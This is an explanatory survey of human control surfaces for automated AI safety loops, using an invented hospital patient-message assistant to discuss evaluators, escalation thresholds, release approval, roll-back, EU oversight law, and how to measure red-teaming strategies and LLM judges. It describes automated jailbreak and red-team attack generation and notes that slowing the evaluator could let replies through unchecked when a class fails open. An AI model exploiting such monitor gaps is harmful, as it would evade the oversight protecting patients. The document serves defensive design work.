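# Human steering interfaces for AI oversight: metrics, coverage views and release roll-back controls

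## Automated safety loops and where people steer them

An automated safety loop is software that repeatedly searches an AI system for failures, confirms them, prepares fixes and releases them. Security teams used to do most of this work themselves. They attacked the system by hand, wrote up what they found and waited for the next release to include the fix. A loop can complete all these steps in hours, sometimes in seconds, which is faster than anyone can read what it produces. Operators therefore set the loop's rules and limits and approve its releases without reading every output. They do this through control surfaces, which are displays with settings that operators can change.

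Malomgré and Simoens (2026) give the fullest description of such controls in *The Alignment Flywheel*, an architecture paper from Ghent University. The paper develops the idea they proposed in an earlier, shorter vision paper, *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), into roles, records and release rules.

### Why nobody can read everything

All the sections use the same example, with invented figures. A hospital uses an AI assistant that drafts 50,000 replies to patients a day. The replies must follow 20 norms, which are written rules that each have a severity. One norm, for instance, is that advice to change a dose must go to a clinician first. The hospital also searches for failures with three automated testing strategies, each of which operators can switch on or off. Strategy A rewords past patient messages. Strategy B assembles new cases from lists of drugs, symptoms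 and lab tests. Strategy C varies a failure that a person supplied.

The hospital's operators have a combined 720 minutes a day for review. Checking one drafted reply against the patient's chart takes 6 minutes, so they can check 120 of the day's 50,000 replies, or 0.24%. Doubling the staff would raise that to 0.48%. A sample this small will almost always miss rare failures. If a type of failure appears in five replies a day, a random sample of 120 would include one about once every 83 days.

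Reviewers tend to read less carefully when they are pushed to read more. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), if every action of an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) gets the same depth of human review, the workload grows in step with volume until reviewers skim, queues stall or the team weakens the check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and attributes it to automation bias, where people trust an automated result and stop forming their own view, and decision fatigue, where repeated approval requests turn approval into a reflex. Both can be well advanced before a failure gets through, so a team with a clean record may already have stopped checking. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds time pressure to the causes. Even alert reviewers miss some errors, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*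 (2026), because those errors occur at rates and in patterns that people don't detect by reading outputs.

The arithmetic is solid, but the psychology is less well established than the confident tone of these works suggests, at least for real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI consists either of controlled studies on artificial checking tasks or of conceptual argument. Readers are therefore unlikely to find a published measurement of how fast a nurse's attention declines over a queue of 120 drafts.

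The alternative is to supervise the process that produces and checks the replies. An operator can decide thousands of present and future cases with one rule, such as sending every draft that mentions a dose change to a nurse. Operators still read individual replies, but they do so to judge whether the rules and automated checks work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 experiment in which sending people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15 percent over blanket review, with false alarms held at one in a hundred harmless cases. The experiment took place in a test environment for covert misbehaviour by AI agents, so the size of the gain may not carry over to patient messages.

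Something similar seems to happen without anyone planning it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports measurements by the AI developer Anthropic in which experienced users of AI agents approved actions automatically more often than novices, but also interrupted the agents more often.

The risk in supervising a process is that a badly chosen rule is wrong for every reply it covers, whereas a misread draft harms one patient. Many of the tools described below let people test such rules before release and reverse them afterwards.

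### From a draft reply to a released fix

Malomgré and Simoens divide the work into a part that runs on every live reply and a part that runs in the background. In the live part, a model called the Proposer produces a candidate, which can be a reply, a tool call or a whole plan. A safety evaluator called the Safety Oracle scores the candidate before anyone uses it, and an enforcement layer then determines what happens to it.

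The evaluator does not know the hospital's rules. It returns a safety score $s$ and a number $u$ for its doubt about that score. The loop's own software attaches a further number, the audit coverage uncertainty $u_a$, which measures how little anyone has checked this class of case from outside. The distinction matters because an evaluator can be very sure of itself about a kind of message that no one has ever tested. Each of the two uncertainties has its own threshold, and the basic policy goes like this:

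- If $u$ or $u_a$ reaches its threshold, the enforcement layer holds the reply back and sends the case for checking.
- If both uncertainties are acceptable and the score is unsafe, it blocks the reply.
- If both are acceptable and the score is safe, it lets the reply go out, though the loop may still audit it later.

Escalation means sending a case to a person or a slower check instead of deciding it automatically. The enforcement layer can also request a revised draft from the model. If the evaluator takes too long to respond, the software stops high-risk actions but may let low-risk ones proceed, provided it logs and escalates them.

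Malomgré and Simoens illustrate the policy with a patient who reports dizziness after starting a new drug. The model drafts a reassuring reply and proposes no clinical review. Even if the evaluator confidently calls the draft safe, the reply does not go out when the loop has hardly tested side-effect questions, because $u_a$ is then too high.

In the background part, a red team of software, people or both looks for failures that this policy would let through. The best targets are replies that the evaluator scores as safe with low uncertainty, since those would reach patients unchecked. The loop ranks suspicious replies partly by the gap $u_{\text{thresh}} - u$, which the authors call "dangerous certainty". The more confidently the evaluator passed a suspicious reply, the sooner someone should look at it.

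A suspected violation remains unconfirmed until the verification team has compared the case with the norms. Software can check some norms mechanically, for example by testing whether a draft contains "stop taking" while the supporting evidence is weak. Other norms need judgement, so those cases go to a human reviewer. If the check confirms a violation, the case becomes a verified breach. Otherwise, the loop records that the system complied, so that the red team wastes less effort on finding the same case again.

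Triage comes next. It groups verified breaches into failure families, meaning groups that appear to share one cause or form; the paper's examples include "unsupported medication advice" and "under-escalated urgent symptoms". It then orders the families by the severity of the norm, by how new the failure is and by how often such cases occur in live use, among other signals. The refinement team takes the family at the top, writes a correction and runs the regression tests, which check that the correction has not broken something that used to work. The result is an update batch, a versioned bundle of fixes, threshold changes and test results that the hospital releases as one unit. (The paper's term is "governance batch".)

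A release manager sends the batch out in stages. In the first, called the canary stage, the batch reaches a small share of traffic, and staff or software monitor it before widening the release. If the measurements get worse, the manager orders a roll-back to an earlier approved version.

A blue team monitors the live system and the loop itself. It measures how productive each testing strategy is, identifies norms that have had little testing, and looks for shifts in live traffic. Most of what an operator sees on a control surface comes from these measurements. In an emergency, the blue team can switch the system into a restricted mode without waiting for a release, as long as it logs the action for later checking.

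The model that writes the replies stays unchanged throughout. Malomgré and Simoens call this patch locality, meaning that many fixes can go into the evaluator and the rules around it without retraining. This appeals to operators because a person can plausibly read, approve and withdraw a small correction, which is hard to do with a retrained model. Malomgré and Simoens ran their software on a synthetic patient portal and on a learned spatial reward surface. They claim only that the parts work together, not that the result is safe for clinical use.

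### Two queues and one record

Work waits in two queues. The verification queue holds suspected breaches, which come from the red team and from live replies that the enforcement layer escalated. The refinement queue holds repair jobs, each built from a group of related confirmed breaches. Automated attackers can generate suspected breaches almost without limit, so separate queues keep duplicates and false alarms from overwhelming the people and programs that write fixes.

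Synthetic attacks and real patients' messages compete for checking capacity in the verification queue. A hospital that turns strategy B up to its maximum could delay the check on a real patient's message while that patient waits for an answer. The queue's priority rules are therefore a safety setting.

Both queues hold only pointers to cases. The cases themselves are stored in an append-only record, where the loop's components can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. Each entry links to the entries it came from. A fix links to the breaches that prompted it, a breach links to the original suspicion, and each live decision includes the version of the evaluator stack that made it. An operator can follow these links to find out why the system blocked a certain reply in March. The loop computes its current state by replaying the entries.

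*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) argues on regulatory grounds that automated attack tools will have to produce audit-ready evidence linking each finding to its fix and to the decision taken about it. A complete record lets someone later find a wrong verdict and everything the loop based on it, though it doesn't make wrong verdicts less likely.

### How much approval existing loops include

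Working safety loops differ greatly in where they involve people. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, November 2025) uses a standard pattern for self-adjusting software, with monitoring, analysis, planning and execution steps that share a store of knowledge. One language model checks every answer before the user sees it and withholds harmful ones. Each harmful answer goes to another model, which writes a new blocking rule in about two seconds, based on either a text pattern or similarity to the offending request. The rule takes effect immediately, without prior approval. Operators can later review rules and switch them off from a dashboard.

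In five trials on 520 harmful requests, an average of 0.27% of the attacks succeeded, and the system wrote about 240 rules per trial. Slater credits the low success rate mainly to the model that reads the answers, and expects the rate would stay low if rule-writing were switched off. The rules make the system faster. They stopped 278 of the 520 requests on arrival, in 11 to 15 milliseconds each, while the answer-reading model needs about a second.

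The rules also blocked 4.38% of harmless requests on average. If that rate held at the hospital, they would stop nearly 2,200 of 50,000 harmless messages a day, possibly before an operator had reviewed any of them. Even if operators reviewed the rules afterward, the volume would still be a problem. The system wrote 240 rules in one pass over 520 requests, and at 6 minutes a rule, the hospital's operators would need 1,440 minutes, or two full days, to review them. Slater also warns that an attacker could provoke the system into writing overly broad rules that shut out legitimate users. The dashboard partly guards against this, but Slater did not test the attack.

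*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that finds a model's failures and retrains the model to fix them. The system composes attacks from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and favours combinations that have worked before. It tests the main model together with its reward model, the component that scores answers during training, because a harmful answer that the reward model scores highly will survive further training. It repairs the reward model first, then uses it to retrain the main model. Finding 4,000 failures took 9 hours and the repair took 4 hours. The share of attacks that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% in a second round of attacks.

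That is a large drop, but it covers only the attacks this kind of search can find, which are single-turn text attacks built from a fixed catalogue. People had a small part in the process. Three security researchers checked a sample of 100 verdicts by the automated judge and agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. Liang and colleagues describe no step where a person approves a repair. A repair spread through a model's weights also leaves no single rule to switch off, so an operator who dislikes the result would have to go back to the earlier model.

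Commercial practice can be more cautious. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a loop that has maintained the security company Sangfor's safety filter since April 2026. Staff confirm the trigger that starts each round of repair, and the new version must pass a release review. Between April and June, the loop closed 14 of 15 new kinds of threat. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the loop had failed twice. Before the loop, staff handled at most three or four threats a month. The pace now depends on how quickly threats appear and new versions pass review, so human approval is one of the limits on the system's speed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which developers or security analysts periodically review requests the filter misjudged and decide whether to move its boundaries.

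### The five control surfaces

Between approving nothing and approving everything there are many possible arrangements, and Malomgré and Simoens propose five control surfaces for them:

- On the strategy surface, operators see how well each testing strategy performs, for example in unique verified breaches per unit of time, and they retire weak strategies and activate stronger ones.
- The norm surface displays coverage, the share of a stated set of norms, situations or live traffic that the loop has tested, and operators redirect the search by changing a norm's severity or adding a norm.
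- Seeded search lets an operator put a worrying example into the verification queue, from which the red team generates variants.
- Deployment feedback presents uncertain live cases as incidents, so that operators can point further testing at the places where the system struggled.
- Release approval and roll-back puts a person's approval or signature, or a staged release, between an update batch and the live system in high-risk settings, and provides the way back to an earlier version.

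Four of these mainly affect where the loop searches for problems. Release approval is the only one that directly controls whether a finished fix reaches patients, and the existing loops differ most in how they handle it. Slater's operators can only undo releases, the ARES pipeline has no approval step, and Sangfor reviews its releases.

Malomgré and Simoens specify the five surfaces but report no trial of them with human operators. Their paper gives each surface one line in an appendix table, with no screen design or estimate of how long it would take to use, and lists the cost of human review among the questions that need further study. It is an open question whether the hospital's operators, with 720 minutes a day, would notice that strategy B had stopped finding anything new, or would misread a coverage display as proof of safety. The relevant evidence comes from neighbouring fields: automated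 testing, software release and the study of people who supervise machines.

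## Deciding which settings people control

Before building these interfaces, the hospital has to decide which settings its operators may change and which decisions must wait for them. Operators who can't change anything can only watch, but every extra setting is another thing they can get wrong, and every decision that waits for a person uses up some of the 720 minutes.

### What each setting changes

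Some settings only redirect the search for failures, so a poor choice wastes testing effort, while others change what patients receive. Operators need to know which kind they are adjusting, and a setting's name doesn't always make that clear.

A norm's severity mostly affects the search. If an operator raises the severity of the dose-change norm in the design by Malomgré and Simoens, the loop attacks that norm more often and handles its failures sooner. The evaluator doesn't become stricter, because it isn't given the norms. Adding a norm doesn't make the evaluator stricter either. The verification team starts to count violations of the new norm as breaches, but the live system can keep sending offending replies until the hospital releases a fix. An operator who has just added a rule could easily assume that it is already in force, so the display should show whether the live system enforces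 it yet.

Switching a testing strategy on or off has no immediate effect on patients. Switching off strategy B frees checking capacity for other work, but the loop then stops testing new combinations of drugs, symptoms and lab tests.

Thresholds directly affect live replies. In the patient-portal demonstration, the evaluator's doubt score $u$ starts at 0.15 and rises with weak evidence, urgency or medication content. The software holds back a draft once $u$ reaches 0.20 for urgent messages, 0.30 for semi-urgent ones and 0.50 for routine ones. An operator who lowered the urgent threshold to 0.15 would therefore hold back every urgent draft.

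In the same software, by contrast, an operator could move the threshold for audit coverage uncertainty ($u_a$) from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing any decisions. The threshold is set at 0.6, and $u_a$ is either 0.15, for a class of case that the loop has already audited, or 0.85, for any other. Before offering a slider, the hospital should replay a day of logged drafts at several thresholds and count how many decisions change.

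Escalation rules determine which cases are sent for checking. Besides the two uncertainties, the design escalates when the evaluator responds too late, when monitoring detects an anomaly, or when the system has blocked and redrafted the same reply too many times. Rules can also loosen the policy. The basic policy holds back every reply in a poorly tested class, but the medical demonstrations do so only if the evidence is insufficient or conflicting and the safety score is below 0.85. This keeps routine, well-supported replies out of the queue, but it also lets an untested kind of reply go straight to a patient if its score is high, which $u_a$ was supposed to prevent. The decision to allow this exception probably matters more than exactly where any threshold is set.

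Release approvals determine who must agree to an update batch. A batch can do more than its description suggests. Malomgré and Simoens describe a fix prompted by a draft that told a patient they could stop taking warfarin, although the evidence conflicted. The norm prohibits "stop taking" only where the evidence doesn't support the advice, but the fix blocks the phrase in every draft. It would block even a correct reply that repeated a doctor's instruction to stop taking a drug. The doubt reported with the fix is 0.05, too low to escalate the case.

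Releases can also move decisions from people to software. The patient-portal demonstration has 15 fixed test cases. At first the system allowed six and escalated nine. After two batches it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none. At a hospital, whoever signed those batches would have ended the escalation of all nine cases without touching any setting marked "human review". (Three of the nine drafts already proposed review by a clinician.)

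### Levels of automation

Engineers faced the same design problem with underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. It focuses on supervisory control, in which a machine makes its own decisions for short periods while a person monitors and occasionally redirects it. Its ten-level scale of automation runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person. At levels in between, the computer acts only if a person approves, acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, or acts first and reports afterwards.

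A safety loop might search for failures without human help but need a person's approval for every release, so a single level of automation can't describe it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a designer can set a level for each. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing part of it. They therefore judge a design mainly by how it affects people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills.

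Robotics researchers later built systems that let users change the level of automation while the machine was running, an approach they called adjustable autonomy. Malomgré and Simoens draw on that work for their three oversight modes.

### Choosing among three modes

| Mode | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Exception handling (low risk) | Confirms failures and prepares fixes | Review anomalies or periodic reports |
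| Batch approval (medium risk) | Groups failures and proposes update batches | Review summaries and authorise releases |
| Item and release approval (high risk) | Finds and groups failures and drafts fixes | Review high-impact cases, approve or change fixes, and sign every batch |

Exception handling takes the least staff time, but it can be hard to do well. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes operators who have very high responsibility and very little to do.

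Malomgré and Simoens match the modes to the risk of a deployment but give no procedure for judging that risk. The hospital could choose a mode for each class of reply by first judging how severe the harm from a wrong reply could plausibly be.

Reversibility matters almost as much. Staff can correct a wrong appointment time with a second message, but they can't undo a double dose that a patient has already taken, and rolling back the software doesn't help that patient. The Flywheel paper counts irreversible operations as high-risk, along with the use of privileged tools.

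The hospital also has to ask whether a person has time to decide. Staff can check at most 120 drafts a day across all classes, so item approval can't cover more than that.

Finally, waiting for a clinician can cause harm. A patient can usually wait when the matter is severe but slow-moving, such as a change to a long-term prescription. But a message about chest pain is both severe and urgent, so holding the draft reply in a queue could be the most dangerous option. In that case, it makes more sense for the software to alert staff and immediately send a fixed message that clinicians have approved in advance, telling the patient to call emergency services.

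Modes chosen by class can conflict when one batch affects several classes, as the "stop taking" fix does. The safest rule is to require the strictest approval that any affected class needs.

### An appointment reply and a dose change

Suppose that 20,000 of the day's 50,000 drafts concern appointments and 40 propose a dose change. Exception handling suits the appointment drafts because there are far too many to read, patients want a quick answer, and a wrong time is usually a nuisance that staff can correct. Software confirms the failures and prepares fixes, while operators look at periodic reports and anomalies, such as a sudden jump in blocked drafts.

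A wrong dose can cause permanent harm, and most patients can wait a few hours for an answer. Reading all 40 drafts takes 240 minutes, a third of the review time. That is a lot of time but feasible, so the hospital chooses item and release approval.

The hospital should make clinician review of dose changes a fixed rule in the enforcement layer, which no score can outweigh, because a dose change can pass the evaluator's score threshold without that review. The patient-portal demonstration computes the score $s$ by subtracting four weighted risks from 1, with a minimum of zero, and blocks a draft if $s$ is below 0.4. The weights are 0.30 for medication content, 0.20 for weak evidence, and 0.25 each for urgency and insufficient review (the gap between the review a case needs and the review the draft proposes). If each risk runs from 0 to 1, a routine dose change with good evidence that would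 go straight to the patient scores $1 - 0.30 - 0.25 = 0.45$, even with medication content and insufficient review at their maximum. If the evaluator's doubt is also acceptable, the draft goes out without a clinician seeing it.

The two classes also need different rules for when the evaluator times out. The Flywheel's timeout rule stops high-risk actions (fails closed) and may let other actions proceed (fails open), but the software must still escalate those other actions.

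Suppose the evaluator times out on 1% of drafts. For dose changes, that is about two drafts in five days, so failing closed adds little work for staff. For appointments, it is 200 drafts a day. Failing closed would leave staff with 1,200 minutes of checking, well over the 720 they have, so the hospital lets these replies go out. Having people review all 200 afterwards would take just as long, so the escalated cases have to go to a slower automated check, which sends staff only the suspicious ones.

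How safe it is to fail open depends on how well the software sorts messages into classes. A patient might write, "Can I move Friday's appointment? The chest tightness is back." If the software files this under appointments and the evaluator times out, an unchecked reply goes to someone who may need an ambulance. The sorting has to work without the evaluator, and a message that fits two classes should get the stricter treatment. If slowing the evaluator down gets replies through unchecked, an attacker also has a reason to do it.

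Longer outages need a separate limit. If the evaluator were down for an hour, more than 800 of the day's 20,000 appointment replies would go out unchecked, assuming they are spread evenly over the day. The Flywheel design includes a circuit breaker, which switches the system into a degraded mode after repeated timeouts. In that mode, the hospital could send only a fixed acknowledgement and pass the messages to staff.

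### Bounds, timing and a journal

Once the hospital has chosen its settings, it needs software that accepts changes only to those settings. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to adjust the training of AI models while it runs.

The training program declares each setting that outsiders may change, with its data type, a description and, where useful, a permitted range. In one example, the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) can be anything from 0 to 0.01. The program also declares actions, such as saving a checkpoint or stopping. People, scripts and AI agents submit requests to one queue, but only people may request destructive actions or change an agent's configuration.

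The training program holds requests until it reaches a control point, which its developers place between training steps. It then applies the waiting requests one at a time, so every accepted change is in place before the next step begins. The sender gets an identifier immediately and a result later. A journal records who asked for what, when, and whether it worked, alongside the measurements from the run.

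A similar register for the hospital, with invented bounds, might look like this:

| Setting | Bounds | When a change takes effect | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a norm | 1 to 5 | Next round of testing | Any operator |
| Strategies A, B and C | On or off, with at least one on | Next round of testing | Any operator |
| Doubt threshold for urgent messages | 0.16 to 0.25 | Next approved release | One operator proposes, another approves |
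| Failing open for appointments | On or off | Off at once, on with the next approved release | Any operator for off, two for on |
| Clinician review of dose changes | Always on | Never | Nobody, from this display |

The register should also name who may withdraw a release. Interactive Training 2 moves an out-of-range number to the nearest bound, so a request for a learning rate of 0.05 becomes 0.01. Rejecting out-of-range entries would be safer than copying this behavior, because an operator at the hospital who typed 2 instead of 0.2 would get 0.25, the loosest threshold allowed.

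Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five training tasks, including sentiment classification, the training of small language models and arithmetic puzzles. Across 52 training rounds, 47 of them guided by an AI agent, the journals record 1,207 successful actions. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy rose from 3.2% in the round without the agent to 23.2% in the best later round. They do not present the scores as controlled comparisons, and picking the best of several rounds would tend to show some improvement anyway. The tests do show that one protocol can handle very different settings and leave a usable record. Because an AI agent did all the steering, they provide no evidence about how well people would use the controls.

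The stated limits matter more at a hospital than in a training run, because training pauses while the agent works out a response, but patients' messages keep arriving. The system also doesn't yet handle an agent's response that arrives after training has moved on. The same problem arises when an operator opens a threshold display at nine and saves a change at noon, after a colleague's release. The Flywheel design partly addresses this by recording in each update batch the version it builds on and rejecting any batch that doesn't fit the permitted upgrade path. Zhang and colleagues say that bounds and permissions can't guarantee safe actions, and that high-stakes use needs approval gates, resource budgets, roll-back policies and task-specific checks.

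### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, so in principle it doesn't rule out the Flywheel's lighter modes.

The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate":

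- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The power to override applies to particular situations, so a hospital that only approves batches would probably still need a way for staff to overrule a single reply. It would also have to decide what a safe halt means for patients waiting for an answer. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

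The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the clause on automation bias, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. At the hospital, the context includes the length of the review queue, which the assistant's provider doesn't control.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 14 is in section 2. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk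 AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, another law firm's briefing, places AI embedded in medical devices under the later date. Whether and when the hospital's assistant must comply therefore depends on how the law classifies it.

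## Measuring how well each testing strategy works

Operators who can switch testing strategies on and off need to know which ones are worth running. They can count the failures each strategy finds, but the result depends on where in the loop they count.

Verification narrows a strategy's suspected breaches, called candidates, to verified breaches, and triage groups those into failure families. The number of candidates measures only how much checking a strategy creates. The number of verified breaches measures how many real violations it exposed, but twenty rewordings of one message can add twenty breaches when there is only one fault to fix. The number of families is closest to the number of separate repairs, since the loop creates one repair job per family, but it also involves the most guesswork because a person or program must decide which breaches belong together.

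Suppose the hospital has run its three strategies for a month, with these results:

| | A (rewords past messages) | B (assembles new cases) | C (varies a supplied failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 400 | 150 | 60 |
| Verified breaches | 120 | 30 | 6 |
| Failure families | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| Hours of running time | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Severity weight of each family | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The operators grade each norm's severity from 1 to 5, but a failure at grade 5 can be far more than five times as bad as one at grade 1, so the hospital converts grades into weights before adding up failures. (The software by Malomgré and Simoens also stores a severity and a separate weight for each norm.) To keep the arithmetic simple, all the families found by one strategy have the same weight.

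### Four measures and their uses

For a strategy with $N$ candidates, $V$ verified breaches and $F$ new families in $H$ hours, the hospital can calculate:

- the attack success rate, $V/N$;
- unique verified breaches per hour, $F/H$, which counts each family once;
- severity-weighted yield, which adds up the weights of the families and divides by $H$;
- cost per new family, which divides the total cost of running the strategy and checking its candidates by $F$.

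Counting "unique" breaches by family ranks the strategies in a different order from counting every breach that isn't an exact copy. The Flywheel design stores a digital fingerprint of each breach before any grouping, but this catches only exact copies. If those were the only breaches excluded, A would score 3.0 an hour, B 1.0 and C 0.24, making A look like the best strategy by far.

| Measure | A | B | C | Decision it suits |
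|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 30% | 20% | 10% | How to use limited checking capacity |
| Families per hour | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Where to spend running time to find more kinds of failure |
| Severity-weighted yield per hour | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Where to spend running time to prevent the most harm |
| Staff minutes per new family | 200 | 50 | 72 | How to use limited staff time |

A has the highest success rate because a smaller share of its candidates are false leads. B finds new families twice as fast as A. C finds the fewest new families, but the ones it finds matter most. The last row is based on people checking every candidate at 6 minutes each, and it excludes computing costs. C finds families more slowly than A, but each one takes about a third as much staff time.

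C's lead on severity-weighted yield depends heavily on the weights. If the hospital gave C's failures a weight of 6 instead of 10, C would tie with B. The hospital should fix the weights before it sees the results, or people will be tempted to adjust them until a favourite strategy wins.

When two strategies find the same family, the display should credit both. Giving all the credit to whichever ran first would make the other look useless.

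Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) also match measures to purposes in *Jailbreak-Zero*. They favour the share of rule categories in which a method finds many failures when the goal is to discover risks, the number of distinct topics when it is to produce safety training data, and resemblance to real users' messages when it is to estimate how often a live product breaks its rules. None of the hospital's four measures captures that resemblance, which may be a reason to keep A. A's rewordings start from what patients wrote, whereas B can produce combinations that no patient would send.

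### Giving each strategy the same chance

A success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each request, from which the researchers kept the most promising, while the other method had one try. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

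Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to one model 50 times each. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best specialised method. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests a useful baseline for the hospital, which could replay unaltered past messages for the same 40 hours and see whether A finds more.

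The hospital's success rate has another weakness. It is calculated per candidate, not per attempt, so a strategy could raise its rate by submitting only its most promising cases. Logging every attempt would reveal this and make it possible to calculate a rate per attempt. Similarly, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that block misuse of AI models, compares filters by serious weaknesses found per thousand test queries, because testers had sent far more queries to some filters than to others. Raw counts and hours taken to make a discovery depend more than such rates do on how much testing took place.

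### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Checking all 610 candidates by hand would take 3,660 minutes, more than five days of the hospital's entire review time. In practice, an automated judge would do much of the checking. The judge is usually a language model that decides whether a reply breaks a rule, and it sometimes flags acceptable replies or misses real failures. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and its recall is the share of real failures that it flags.

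If the judge had a precision of 0.625, only 75 of A's 120 verified breaches would be real, and A's success rate would fall from 30% to about 19%.

That figure comes from a real judge, one of several compared in *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025). The researchers needed a judge for a competition in which teams tested the safety of AI coding assistants. They measured how well each candidate detected malicious code in a held-out tenth of their labelled conversations, roughly 145 cases. The table shows three of the judges. Its last column, specificity, is the share of harmless cases that a judge correctly clears, which can be calculated from the other figures.

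| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model, given only instructions | 0.625 | 0.988 | 0.639 | 0.12 |
| CodeBERT, a small model further trained for the task | 0.750 | 0.941 | 0.775 | 0.52 |
| Mid-sized general model, further trained for the task | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.793 | 0.86 |

The large model caught nearly every real failure, but mostly because it flagged nearly everything. About 60% of the test cases were real failures, so a judge that flagged every case would have had a precision of about 0.60. Horal and colleagues chose the judge with a precision of 0.882, even though it missed a quarter of the real failures. Their planning software used the verdicts to decide what to attack next, and false alarms would have led it to attack weaknesses that didn't exist. A judge that does well on one kind of failure evidently won't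 necessarily do well on another. For detecting malicious explanations, Horal and colleagues chose the large model they had rejected for code, because its precision on that task was 0.846.

The hospital has more reason to worry about recall. The red team puts less effort into cases that verification has cleared, so a missed breach can steer the search away from a real fault. The hospital could use a high-recall judge to discard obviously harmless cases and have people check the rest, but a judge that clears only 12% of harmless cases would save those people little work.

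The hospital also can't borrow a precision figure from someone else's test. Precision depends on how many of the cases are real failures, and a strategy's candidates may contain far fewer than a test set does. The standard correction uses recall and specificity instead, which don't depend on that share. It comes from medical screening, where it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $q_1$ the recall and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge flags a share $q_1$ of the real failures and a share $1 - q_0$ of the harmless cases, so the share it flags overall is

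$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

Suppose the hospital's judge has the same recall (0.75) and specificity (0.86) as the one Horal and colleagues chose. It flagged 30% of A's candidates, so the estimated true failure rate is $(0.30 + 0.86 - 1)/(0.75 + 0.86 - 1)$, or about 26%, which is around 105 of the 400 candidates. The judge caught about 79 of these failures and missed 26, and the other 41 of its 120 flags were false alarms. Its precision on A's candidates is therefore about 0.66, well below the 0.882 measured in the competition, even though its recall and specificity are the same.

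C's result is more doubtful. This judge would raise about eight false alarms among 60 harmless cases, and C has only six breaches. The formula therefore gives a negative rate, which means that all six could be false. C's first place depends on these few cases. If two of its five families turned out not to be real, its severity-weighted yield would fall to 1.2, level with B's. People can read all six cases in 36 minutes, so the hospital doesn't need to rely on a formula here.

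The corrected rate is also uncertain, because the hospital has to estimate recall and specificity from cases that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the hospital had labelled 100 real failures and 100 harmless cases, the 95% interval for A's true rate would run from about 14% to 37%. Those cases would take at least 1,200 minutes to review. The paper also shows that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. For this judge the crossover is at about 36%, so all three of the hospital's raw rates are probably too high.

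A correction that works for one strategy can fail for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem in comparisons between AI models. The correction formula's denominator, known as Youden's $J$, measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, and a low value magnifies every error in the formula's other figures. On biology exam questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying one model's correction to both there produced a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

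A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge misses more failures on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. The hospital would need separate labelled samples for A, B and C. Labelling 30 flagged cases each from A and B, and all six from C, would take 396 minutes.

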